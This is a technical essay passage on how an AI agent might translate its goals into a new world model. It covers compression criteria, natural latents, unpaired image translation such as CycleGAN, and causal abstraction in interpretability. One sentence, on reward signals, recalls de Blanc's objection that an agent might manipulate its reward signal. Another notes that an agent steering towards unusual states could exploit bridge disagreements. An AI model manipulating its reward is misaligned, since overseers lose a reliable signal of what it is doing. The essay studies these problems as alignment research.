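- all objects that a word covers are equally likely.

Mollica considers the last condition the least well motivated. It holds for the toy region, where all patterns with the same count are equally likely, but it need not hold for every bridge.

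### Choosing what the coarse model should predict

Physicists and economists rarely want to forecast everything. Wolpert, Grochow and Libby (2014), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, propose that the best coarse description predicts the "observables of interest" as accurately as possible while keeping computation low. They call this state space compression. In the toy region, following the count means updating one number instead of the pattern's 100 cells, so the coarse description is better if the count is the observable of interest.

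The count evolves by its own rules, but so does the number of cells that are on in each half of the region, so that property isn't enough to single out the count. A description in which every state is the same has the simplest dynamics of all. Someone has to choose the observables, and choosing the count because the goal depends on it assumes the bridge that the agent is looking for. Wolpert and colleagues also try several measures of accuracy and report that each has different implications for the best compression.

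The choice of bridge matters for real temperatures. In classical physics, temperature is proportional to the average energy of the atoms' motion, so a programmer could define the goal by either. In quantum physics, atoms keep moving even at absolute zero. The atoms of a diamond are light and tightly bound, and at room temperature they move about as energetically as classical atoms would at roughly 800 kelvin. A bridge that matches motion sends the diamond to a very hot old state. An agent told to keep it at 300 kelvin could never cool it enough, because its atoms would move too energetically even at absolute zero. A bridge that matches thermometer readings sends the diamond to an old state at 300 kelvin.

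M0 predicts heat flow correctly through the thermometer bridge, but it predicts X-ray scattering better through the motion bridge, because scattering depends on how far the atoms stray from their places. An agent that counts all predictions equally might choose either bridge, depending on how much X-ray data M1 covers. I think most programmers would have meant the thermometer, but that depends on why they wanted the region at that temperature, which neither model records.

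### Using the old utility function

The most direct distortion measure would be the error in utility, meaning how far off the agent is about a state's value when it treats that state as another. We used this measure to get the 0.84 bits for the temperature band, but only because we had already said how U applies to patterns of cells. To score a bridge φ this way, the agent would have to compare U(φ(s)) with the true value of the new state s, which is what it is trying to find. If it uses U∘φ as the true value, every φ has zero distortion, including the constant map.

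The same difficulty affects learned models that keep only the information relevant to reward. Kim describes systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as moving away from faithful images towards this kind of compression. Such a system learns which differences matter from the rewards it receives during training. An agent with only an old utility function receives no rewards in its new model, and adding a reward signal would bring back de Blanc's objection that the agent might manipulate the signal.

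The agent knows the utility of every old state, so applying U to old states isn't circular. It could merge old states that have the same utility and then look for a bridge to the smaller model. This would save the bits used to encode distinctions that don't affect the goal, but it can also destroy the evidence for the right bridge. In the circular building, the goal was to stand in old room 17. If the agent merges the other 99 rooms, the only evidence left is room 17's own colour, which about six new rooms share. The colours of the other rooms identified the shift by 30. The agent should therefore use the whole old model to find the bridge, and discard detail only when it evaluates states.

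## When translation is guaranteed: natural latents

Every criterion so far ranks candidate bridges, and several of the rankings ended in ties. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) instead study when an agent can be certain that its concepts will translate into another model, whatever that model turns out to be. Their answer concerns latents, the variables in a world model that an agent never observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a coin. Goals often depend on such variables. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, the inputs to human values are latent variables in people's world models, not low-level states of the universe.

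### Two strangers and a drink

The same two researchers had earlier posed the question as a puzzle about a bar. A foreign customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a drawing on the menu to check, the customer says yes, and the drink that arrives is what the customer expected. The customer and the bartender are both ideal Solomonoff reasoners.

Pointing at an object doesn't settle which category is meant. If the bartender sorted drinks by strength and the customer by colour, the customer could point at a blue drink and get a pink one that was equally strong. MDL doesn't usually help with this, because it measures only the length of a program, not what its parts stand for.

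The proposed solution treats each glass that both have seen as a string xᵢ. Each agent looks for one summary string Λ, plus a string of details dᵢ for each glass, such that a fixed machine turns Λ and dᵢ into xᵢ. The summary has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: Λ and all the details together are about as short as any strings of this form that produce every glass.
- Redundancy: for each glass separately, Λ and some string of details are about as short as any description of that glass alone.

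Suppose two glasses share a recipe of 1,000 patternless bits, and each also has 5,000 patternless bits of its own, such as the positions of its bubbles. Ignoring small overheads, the shortest description of both takes 11,000 bits, and the shortest description of either one alone takes 6,000.

| Summary Λ | Bits for both glasses | Bits for glass 1 alone | Bits for glass 2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
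| Nothing | 12,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The recipe | 11,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| The recipe and the bubbles in glass 1 | 11,000 | 6,000 | 11,000 |

The empty summary fails mediation because the sender has to state the recipe twice. The longest summary fails redundancy because a description of glass 2 doesn't need the bubbles in glass 1. Only the recipe meets both conditions, which makes it a natural latent.

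The theorem behind this says that if Λ and Λ′ are summaries of the same glasses, Λ meets the mediation condition to within ε bits, and Λ′ meets the redundancy condition to within ε′ bits, then K(Λ′|Λ) is at most a constant multiple of ε + ε′ + log K(x), where x is all the glasses together. The proof uses the fact that a nearly shortest program for a glass contains almost nothing that a machine couldn't recover from the glass. Given the glass and the program's length, the machine can run all programs of that length and note which ones print the glass. There are few of them, so a short index picks out the right one. Each glass therefore yields Λ′ with few extra bits. The glasses have nothing in common beyond Λ, so anything that both yield must already be in Λ.

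If the customer and the bartender each find a natural latent, the theorem applies in both directions, and a short program turns either summary into the other. When the bartender mixes a new glass from one summary and fresh details, the customer's summary compresses it equally well. If the bar serves several drinks, the agents also sort the glasses into groups, so that each group has its own nonempty summary and glasses in different groups share no information. There is at most one such grouping, because two glasses belong in the same group exactly when they share information.

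Both agents must use the same reference machine, or the lengths of the interpreters must be added to the errors. The error term also makes the theorem useless for tiny models like the corridor, because it includes log K(x) multiplied by an unknown constant, and log K(x) is about 20 for a million bits of observations.

Many sets of strings have no natural latent. Two strings have one only if their mutual information and their common information, which Bennett and colleagues distinguished, are nearly equal. In the example, the recipe's 1,000 bits are the whole difference between 12,000 and 11,000. Wentworth and Lorell expect such simple structure to be common once the agents take their shared background knowledge as given. One reader wanted a proof that these latents exist, and suggested building examples by feeding random strings to a long fixed program. The reader also thought that categories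 depend on what agents care about. For example, a customer with a nut allergy would sort drinks by an ingredient that hardly affects the length of their descriptions.

### The conditions in terms of probability

The 2025 theorem replaces strings with random variables. Alice and Bob each have a model with a latent, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, and both models describe two observations, X₁ and X₂. The theorem uses three conditions:

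- Agreement: both models give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about anything else.
- Mediation: in each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given that model's latent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λᴬ, and so does X₂ alone.

Alice's latent is natural if it meets the last two conditions. By the theorem, Λᴬ is then a function of Λᴮ, whichever mediating latent Bob uses.

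The exact case has a short proof. By redundancy, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal Λᴬ, so they always equal each other. This equality concerns only the observations, so by agreement it also holds in Bob's model. Given any value of Λᴮ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. For example, if two independent dice always match, each must land on one fixed number every time. Each value of Λᴮ therefore leaves only one possible value for Λᴬ.

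Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that no condition weaker than redundancy can guarantee translation into every mediating latent. Bob could use the raw record X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Λᴬ is to be a function of every latent Bob might use, X₁ must therefore determine it, and by the same argument so must X₂. The result requires Alice's latent to be a mediator, since otherwise, as a reader pointed out, a constant would qualify because it is a function of anything. It also requires that Bob be free to choose awkward latents such as raw records. If Alice knew that he never did, a weaker condition might be enough.

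The theorem has an approximate form, with errors in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the latent. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λᴬ|X₁) or H(Λᴬ|X₂), the average number of bits needed to state the latent after seeing one observation. If Bob's latent has mediation error ε and neither of Alice's redundancy errors exceeds δ, then

H(Λᴬ|Λᴮ) ≤ ε + 2δ.

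A bound in bits also limits how often a translation is wrong. If h bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess is wrong with probability at most h/2.

### Two thousand flips of one coin

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether most are heads or tails, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches, X₁ and X₂, are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between them.

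Let Alice's latent be the majority in batch 1. Batch 1 determines it exactly, and batch 2 leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins with a bias close to one half. The formula gives a bound of about 0.12 bits. Adding the two redundancy errors separately tightens it to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives 0.041 bits. Bob, who thinks in terms of the bias, can therefore infer Alice's majority with an error rate of less than 3%.

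Alice's majority translates well, but it isn't a natural latent, because it leaves out most of what the batches share. A calculation for this coin gives the errors of four candidates, with the larger redundancy error where the two differ:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.88 | 0 |
| The majority in batch 1 | 2.94 | 0.058 |
| Which tenth of the scale contains the bias | 0.96 | 0.31 |
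| The exact bias | 0 | infinite |

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses a similar example, a die rolled in two batches of 1,000. It treats the bias, to reasonable precision, as a latent that either batch approximately determines and that is therefore unique up to approximate isomorphism (each version nearly determines the others). The coin figures are a reason for caution, because two agents whose latents both had the errors in the third row could differ by up to 1.6 bits, about half of the 3.3 bits needed to name a tenth.

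Finer intervals reduce the mediation error but increase the redundancy error, because more coins fall near a boundary. More flips don't remove this tradeoff or shrink both errors towards zero. With a million flips in each batch and 316 intervals, both errors are about the same as before, though they are smaller relative to the information the batches share, which rises from 3.9 bits to 8.9.

### What this settles about bridges

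The circular building shows what the theorem adds to the two-part score. Suppose for now that the new survey corrects no colours and only shifts the numbering by 30. The agent wakes in a random room and walks past ten rooms in order. X₁ is the first five colours and X₂ is the next five. With 16 colours there are about a million sequences of five, so the chance that the same sequence appears at two places in the building is about 0.5%. Barring such a coincidence, either half determines the starting room. Given the starting room, both halves are fixed, so they are independent. The old number of the starting room is therefore a natural latent.

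The new survey gives the same probabilities to all sequences of colours, and the new room number is a mediator, so by the theorem the new number determines the old one. Only the shift by 30 gives the right answer, whatever the code or reference machine, and no tie-break is needed. The theorem also rules out the bridge that swapped old rooms 17 and 52, which scored only 20 bits worse than the shift. That bridge fails because a walk from new room 22 shows the colours that followed old room 52, not those that followed old room 17.

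When the conditions hold only approximately, admissible bridges can differ, but only by a bounded amount. If two bridges each give the wrong old value with probability at most 3%, they disagree at most 6% of the time. This bound is an average over states, so an agent that steers towards unusual states could still find the ones where the bridges disagree.

The five corrected colours affect up to 50 of the 100 starting rooms, because each corrected room lies on ten of the possible walks. M0 gives most of the resulting colour sequences a probability of zero, so the two models no longer agree. If the agent compares the models only on sequences that both allow, the theorem fixes the bridge for at least 50 starting rooms. It gives no guarantee for the others, although the two-part score still extends the shift to all of them.

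An agent usually changes its model because the old one made wrong predictions, so the two models will rarely agree about everything. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about two parts of the world, and suggest that scientists could use natural latents over those parts to make their concepts survive future theories. Temperature is their standard example. Any moderately large chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and distant chunks are nearly independent given that temperature. If the observations are thermometer readings at two distant places, and the classical and quantum models agree about them, the quantum model's latents must determine the classical temperature. If the observations also include X-ray scattering from a diamond, the classical model mispredicts the scattering and the guarantee no longer holds, so someone still has to choose the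 observations.

The theorem doesn't settle the other small examples either. In de Blanc's corridor, three moves from the left end reach the right end in M0 but not in M1, so the two models predict different observations. In the button box, the two models make the same predictions, but no observation determines whether the mechanism is on or off.

### When predictions almost agree

The approximate theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but still requires exact agreement. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows why with an example. A channel takes a million random bits as input and either copies them to its output or, if the hardware is broken, outputs unrelated random bits. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the channel working, and Bob assigns the same probability to it being broken.

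For Alice, the empty latent is natural with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the million-bit message is natural with a similar error. The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits. Longer messages make this gap as large as we like, so in general the difference between predictions does not bound the difference between latents.

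A change of model can easily look like this. Fifty bits is as much evidence as fifty coin tosses that all match a prediction, and an agent could collect it in a minute. One reader doubted that this was a flaw, since a short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a subject. Another suggested that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent for each of the hypotheses "working" and "broken" instead of looking for one that covers both.

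*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* also describes a partial repair, which builds a latent by resampling each variable from its distribution given the others. For the channel, the two agents' resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message. A similar bound holds in general, but it grows with the number of variables.

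The algorithmic version avoids the problem in this form, because it compares descriptions of the same observations and uses no predictive distributions. A reader objected that both agents must then have the same data. Another comment used water as a test case, since we want it to be the same concept before and after people learn that it is H₂O, even though that discovery changes their predictions.

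### Latents that the observations don't determine

Redundancy also excludes many ordinary concepts. A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrates this with a room where cold fogs the mirror and causes goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin provide no further information about each other. Given the mirror, the skin adds almost nothing about the temperature. But neither determines the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a "stochastic" natural latent. The theorem that guarantees translation requires a deterministic one, such as whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

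A 2025 proof was meant to show that every approximate stochastic latent comes with a deterministic one whose errors are at most about nine times larger, but one of its steps was invalid. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, verified by a proof-checking program, with a factor of 1,771. Other contributors have since reduced the factor to 96, and one reported that it can't be lower than 1.948. Even 96 is too large for most purposes. If the stochastic errors add up to 0.01 bits, the bound on the deterministic errors is 0.96 bits, and a yes-or-no latent holds at most 1 bit.

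If an agent wants to keep the room at exactly 20 degrees, the guarantee covers only the translation of whether the mirror fogs. More generally, another reader of Wentworth and Lorell's work objected that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

### Shared parts of several models

Natural latents presuppose that the agents have already divided the world into separate observations. A proposal from December 2025 tries to do without that division. It builds on the algorithmic Markov condition, which applies to a set of strings joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each string's parents are the strings with arrows pointing to it. The condition holds if the complexity of all the strings together equals the sum of each string's complexity given its parents, up to a small error. With arrows from Λ to x₁ and from Λ to x₂, for example, it becomes

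K(Λ, x₁, x₂) = K(Λ) + K(x₁|Λ) + K(x₂|Λ),

which is the mediation condition for two glasses in another form.

The proposal applies the same idea to whole world models, each treated as a function from sensory input to predictions or actions. Suppose models A and B each take 500 bits to describe, but the shortest description of both together takes 700. That description might consist of a shared function of 300 bits, which turns input into beliefs about strawberries, and two functions of 200 bits, which turn those beliefs into each agent's predictions. The lengths add up to exactly 700, so the shared function counts as an abstraction that both models use. With only one model, there would be no reason to divide it this way, since its shortest description could be a single undivided program.

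If M0 and M1 shared such a function, and the old utility U depended only on its output, the agent could compute that output in M1 and apply U to it. This would help only with goals about things that affect the models' predictions. In the button box, M0 and M1 are the same function, which returns a click for every press. Their shortest joint description is that function written once, and it contains no mechanism that could be on or off.

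## Horses to zebras: the simplest mapping between two sets of images

An ambiguity like the one in the button box arises when a program learns to translate pictures. In 2017, several groups trained neural networks on a set of horse photographs and a set of zebra photographs, with no horse matched to any zebra. The networks still learned to turn a new horse into the corresponding zebra, though many other maps would have met the training objective equally well. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, proposed that the networks find the intended map because it is the simplest. Their work tests the idea behind short bridges on a problem where people can check the map by looking at its output.

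### What the training objective leaves open

These methods train two maps together, h from domain A to domain B and h′ back, under two constraints. First, the outputs of h should be indistinguishable from real images in B. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these outputs from real images, while h learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. This arrangement is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Second, translating an image and then translating it back should restore the original, so h′(h(x)) = x. This constraint is called circularity.

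Galanti and colleagues show the gap with handbags and shoes. Suppose the map turns every striped bag into a checkerboard shoe and every checkerboard bag into a striped shoe. If the two patterns are equally common, the output still looks like a fair sample of shoes, and the reverse map swaps the patterns back. With this map, an agent that valued striped bags would come to value checkerboard shoes.

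Any reversible rearrangement Π of the images in B that leaves their distribution unchanged can be added to the translation without violating either constraint. The map h becomes Π∘h, which translates and then rearranges, and h′ becomes h′∘Π⁻¹, which undoes the rearrangement before translating back. The round trip from A is then h′∘Π⁻¹∘Π∘h, which equals h′∘h. With only ten equally likely images in each domain, 10! or 3,628,800 one-to-one maps satisfy both constraints, and with a continuous range of images there are infinitely many.

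*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) proves that any two exact solutions of CycleGAN, the system that turned horses into zebras, differ only by a rearrangement of image set A that preserves its distribution. If h and k are two solutions and h′ is the inverse of h, then h′∘k is such a rearrangement, and applying h after it gives k. There are therefore exactly as many solutions as there are such rearrangements.

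### Depth in place of program length

The simplicity hypothesis is that, among the maps whose outputs look like images from B, the least complex one approximates the intended map. Galanti and colleagues define a function's complexity as the smallest number of layers in a neural network that computes it. Each layer applies a reversible linear map and then a Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a fixed factor. They propose depth as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, with layers corresponding to a universal machine's basic instructions. On this account, earlier researchers succeeded because they chose networks deep enough to produce convincing images but too shallow to compute scrambled maps.

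Depth thus takes the place of L(φ) in the two-part score, and the discriminator's success takes the place of the residual. The method picks the shallowest map that keeps the discriminator's success below a threshold, rather than minimizing the sum of the two terms.

In their toy example, A is a line segment of evenly spread points (x, 0.5), with x between 0 and 1, and B is the segment of points (x, 2). The intended map moves each point straight up. A network with a single layer of two units can compute only two maps that fit, the intended one and its mirror image. As x increases, the horizontal position of its output either always rises or always falls. To keep the points evenly spread, a rising map has to leave x unchanged, and a falling one has to send x to 1 − x. A map that swapped the left and right halves of the segment would need a sudden jump, which takes a larger network to approximate.

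Simplicity is less powerful than the segment example suggests. On a segment, every continuous, reversible map that keeps points evenly spread is one of these two, however deep the network. In two dimensions there can be infinitely many such maps. If the points fill a disc, for example, we can turn each ring by an angle that varies continuously with its radius. A limit on depth can exclude the complicated maps. But turning the whole disc by one fixed angle is a linear map, which any layer can include without adding depth, so infinitely many maps still tie for the smallest depth. A code that counted bits would at least include the bits needed to state the angle.

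### Counting the maps that remain

Galanti and colleagues call a function from a domain to itself a density-preserving mapping if a discriminator can barely tell its outputs from the original images. Their main theorem bounds the number of minimal maps from A to B by the number of density-preserving mappings of A that are at most twice as deep as the minimal maps. The same holds for B, so the smaller number is the bound.

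This follows from the rearrangement argument in reverse. If h₁ and h₂ are minimal maps of depth C, then mapping A to B with h₁ and back with the inverse of h₂ preserves the distribution of A. The inverse of a Leaky ReLU network needs no more layers than the network itself, so the round trip has depth at most 2C. With h₂ fixed, each h₁ gives a different density-preserving mapping. The formal count treats two maps as one if their networks process images similarly at every layer. It also assumes that a function has essentially one minimal network, which Galanti and colleagues prove only for networks with one hidden layer.

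The bound is useful only if density-preserving mappings are rare. To check, the researchers trained networks to map a set of images to itself, with a bonus for changing the images. They report that across six sets, including male faces and shoes, they found no density-preserving mapping apart from the identity. Shallow networks copied the image despite the bonus, and somewhat deeper ones changed only the background colour. The deepest learned other maps, but mapping an image there and back did not recover the original.

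The researchers' figures can be read less favourably. On male faces, the 12-layer network moved far from the identity (an average change of 0.45, against 0.09 with four layers). Its discrepancy, which measures how easily a discriminator separates outputs from real images, was 0.17. The researchers accepted a discrepancy of about 0.2 when they took six layers as the minimal depth for translating male faces into female ones. Scores from different training runs are only roughly comparable, but at twice that minimal depth, which is the depth that matters for the theorem, only the failed round trip disqualified these maps.

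### Faces at six layers and at twelve

Galanti and colleagues tested their hypothesis on images of 64 by 64 pixels, but not on horses and zebras. They used DiscoGAN, a system similar to CycleGAN, with eight or ten layers. CycleGAN evaluates images patch by patch and has shortcuts between distant layers, which could hide the effect of depth.

They first removed the circularity constraint and kept only the discriminator for the target domain, a setup that earlier papers had presented as a failing baseline. The results looked well aligned for male and female faces, blond and black hair, faces with and without eyeglasses, and shoes and their outlines. The method found no meaningful map between handbags and shoes. So the circularity constraint often isn't necessary, but a suitable network depth wasn't always enough.

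Next they varied the depth. To measure alignment, they compared the input face with the output face using a face-recognition network, whose similarity score is 1 for an exact copy. Two of the six tasks show the pattern:

| Layers | Blond to black hair: discrepancy | Blond to black hair: similarity | Removing eyeglasses: discrepancy | Removing eyeglasses: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.467 | 0.365 | 0.323 | 0.470 |
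| 6 | 0.214 | 0.287 | 0.159 | 0.391 |
| 8 | 0.092 | 0.240 | 0.071 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.082 | 0.114 |
| 12 | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.125 |
| 14 | 0.081 | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.146 |

With four layers, similarity is high, but the outputs don't pass for images from the target domain. From eight to ten layers, similarity falls by more than half while the discrepancy hardly changes. The deeper networks still produce convincing faces, but of other people, and the discriminator can't detect this.

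Two of the paper's tables are inconsistent about where the drop occurs for male and female faces. At eight layers, the male-to-female similarity is 0.103 in one table and 0.280 in the other. At ten layers, it is 0.106 in both. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so small differences in them may be noise.

Using depth as the measure also mattered. The researchers refitted each male-to-female map with an 18-layer network and added up the absolute values of its weights, a common measure of a network's complexity. The map from the 12-layer network, which had lost the alignment, had the smallest total, 164,200, compared with 228,700 for the well-aligned six-layer map. Choosing the map with the smallest total would therefore have given the wrong one, much as changing the reference machine can change which bridge is selected.

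Shallow networks align well but produce blurry images, so Galanti and colleagues proposed a two-step algorithm. It first trains a six-layer network g, then trains a deeper network h to fool the discriminator while staying close to g's outputs.

| Network | Male to female: similarity | Discrepancy | Blond to black: similarity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers (g) | 0.267 | 0.230 | 0.287 | 0.214 |
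| Eight layers, alone | 0.280 | 0.077 | 0.240 | 0.092 |
| Eight layers, guided by g | 0.316 | 0.087 | 0.293 | 0.136 |
| Twelve layers, alone | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Twelve layers, guided by g | 0.197 | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.092 |

At twelve layers, guidance roughly doubles the similarity, but the result is still lower than g's. At eight layers, the guided network has the best similarity in the table and a slightly worse discrepancy than the unguided one. The simple map helps to choose among complex ones, but it helps less as the second network gets deeper.

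### Why mirror images survive

Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that symmetry limits their method. DiscoGAN sometimes maps cars in one pose to cars in the mirrored pose, which they compare to sending x to 1 − x on the segment. Suppose a linear map W, such as a reflection, preserves the distribution of the signals at some layer. The next layer begins with a linear map, so we can combine W with it and get a mirrored map exactly as deep as the intended one. A scramble that no linear map can express needs extra layers, so a limit on depth can exclude it. The left-end and right-end maps of de Blanc's corridor tied for a similar reason.

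Moriakov and colleagues trained CycleGAN to translate between two types of magnetic resonance brain scan, then flipped its outputs from left to right. The flip raised the loss on test images only from 0.83 to 1.01, but the match to the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels, which corresponds to about seven times the squared error.

Adding a term that rewards leaving an image unchanged could distinguish the two maps. With a weight of 10 on this term, the loss was 0.46 for the normal outputs and 2.31 for the flipped ones. But this works only if left in one set of scans means left in the other. If a hospital had stored one set reversed, the term would favour the wrong map.

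### What later work changed

The same researchers kept the simplicity hypothesis in *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) and built new algorithms on it. Later work counts against their expectation that density-preserving mappings are rare. In *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2024), Shrestha and Fu proved that any distribution with a continuous, positive density on a domain without holes has a continuous density-preserving mapping other than the identity. This result doesn't refute the simplicity hypothesis, which concerns only simple mappings.

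An experiment by Moriakov and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the idea that the network learns the simplest map. They trained CycleGAN to translate handwritten digits into handwritten digits from the same collection. The simplest map presumably returns each image unchanged, but the network learned to exchange digits, for example 2 and 6. Which map is simplest depends on the architecture. This network had to compress each image through a bottleneck, with no shortcut past it, so copying an image may have been no easier than redrawing it as another digit.

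Newer image translators don't rely on shallow networks. *PRISM* (2026) trains without a discriminator, and describes an earlier method that attaches small adapters to a pretrained image generator. *UniCycleFlow* (2026) replaces the two maps with a single flow that runs in either direction, but keeps a round-trip constraint. Better images don't remove the ambiguity. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (Shrestha and Fu, 2025) shows that flow-based translators, like CycleGAN, can turn photographs into cartoons of unrelated people.

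Applying an information criterion to the pairing doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Learning to Match Unpaired Data with Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2025) looks for the joint distribution of the two domains with the least entropy. With four equally likely images on each side, all 24 one-to-one pairings have the minimum entropy of 2 bits, so the criterion favors them over vaguer pairings but doesn't distinguish among them.

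Two remedies come with proofs, and both add information about which images correspond. The 2024 method of Shrestha and Fu uses labels that translation should preserve, such as hair colour, and requires one map to match the distributions for every label at once. For example, bell curves centred at 0 and 1 are each symmetric, but no single reflection preserves both. If the labelled distributions are different enough, only the intended map meets the requirement. In a test that rotated digits by 90 degrees, the method's average perceptual distance from the correct image was 0.11, compared with 0.25 or more for rival methods.

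In *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) return to simplicity, which they measure by how few inputs affect each output. Suppose A is a cloud of points with three independent coordinates, all following the same bell curve, and B is an identical cloud. A limit on depth allows every rotation of the cloud. Most rotations make each output depend on several inputs, so the new measure excludes them and leaves 48 maps, because the three coordinates can come in 6 orders and each can keep or flip its sign.

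One matched pair, a point in A and its true counterpart in B, is then enough to identify the right map. A reflection moves every value of a coordinate except the middle one, so a randomly chosen point almost certainly rules out every wrong map. In a two-dimensional test, one pair reduced the average error from 0.83 to 0.17. With rotated digits, one pair gave an error of 0.20, against 0.60 for CycleGAN. Turning outlines into rotated shoes took ten pairs, since real images meet the theorem's conditions only approximately. The theorem also assumes that the pair is exact.

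For an agent with a bridge problem, a matched pair would be a new state and the old state that someone has confirmed it corresponds to. In the button box, being told once that p is "on" would be enough. But that pair has to come from someone who knows what "on" meant and can recognise it in the new mechanism.

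## Mapping neural networks to algorithms and to each other

Researchers can run a neural network and a hand-written algorithm on the same inputs, record every internal value of both, and change those values to see what happens. This gives them as many matched pairs of states as they like for choosing a map from the network, a complicated model, to the algorithm, a simple one. But these pairs don't determine which map to choose, because a flexible map can compute the algorithm's states itself instead of finding them in the network.

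### When does a network run an algorithm?

Philosophers once proposed that a physical system runs a program if some mapping takes the system's states to the program's states and preserves the transitions between them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that "triviality arguments" convinced many people that this condition is too easy to meet. Their account uses causal abstraction, which also requires the map to preserve the effects of interventions, so changing a part of the system must have the same effect, after translation, as changing the corresponding variable of the algorithm.

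One example is a small network that takes four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" if the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) both match or both differ. An algorithm for this task has two internal variables, "x₁ = x₂" and "x₃ = x₄", and checks whether they agree. The network's first layer has four units, which hold x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, with negative values replaced by 0. The first two units are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so a map can read the first variable from them and the second variable from the other two.

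An interchange intervention tests this map. We run the network on the base input (0,0,1,0), where only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". We then run it on a source input, (1,0,0,0), where the first pair doesn't match, and copy the values of the first two units from the source run into the base run. With "x₁ = x₂" changed to false, the algorithm answers "true" because neither pair matches, and the network should too. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

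In larger networks, information about one variable is usually spread over many units. Researchers therefore pass a layer's activations (the numbers its units hold) through an invertible function called an alignment map. They assign some of the resulting coordinates to each variable, swap those coordinates, and convert the result back into activations. They train the map to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

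Even a tiny map can change which algorithm a system appears to run. Geiger and colleagues describe a system that computes "x₁ = x₂" and the final answer, each directly from the inputs, and never computes "x₃ = x₄". Checking whether its two variables agree gives the truth value of "x₃ = x₄", so a map with one logic gate turns this system into the algorithm that computes both equalities. To set "x₃ = x₄" to true, we would have to set one of the system's variables to a value that depends on the other. Whether that counts as a single intervention depends on which operations we treat as basic.

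### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the alignment map, interventions don't help. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, like the set of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
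- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer lead to that output.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm, and at least one spare unit per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind current language models, almost surely meet the second condition if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail in theory, but they consider it reasonable in practice.

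The proof builds the map layer by layer. Take a layer that should hold a variable v:

- Only countably many activations can occur in the layer, while there are uncountably many real numbers. The map can therefore give each activation a list of coordinates in which every entry is unique to that activation. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and with it the value of v.
- A swap combines one coordinate from the source run with the other coordinates from the base run. The first determines the source's value of v and the rest determine everything about the base run, so together they determine the algorithm's answer.
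- No ordinary run produces this mixture of coordinates, so the map is still free to send it anywhere. The proof sends it to an unused activation from which the later layers give the algorithm's answer. Each answer has uncountably many such activations, which is enough for all the mixtures.

With 1,000 inputs and one variable, there are 999,000 mixtures, and the map contains the right answer for each. It resembles the lookup table for the circular building, but it can be much shorter because, for a finite set of inputs, a program could construct it from the network and the algorithm. Such a map is therefore at most a constant longer than the algorithm, which may be a single line.

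### What trained maps can do

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. In their first task, the network compares two pairs of vectors, as in the small example above. The network had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially in the third layer for two of the three algorithms they tested. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which seems to show where the network stores the result of each comparison. With a ten-layer nonlinear map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer of the network.

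In the same test on untrained networks with random weights, the most complex map still reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80%. Simpler maps gradually caught up as the networks trained.

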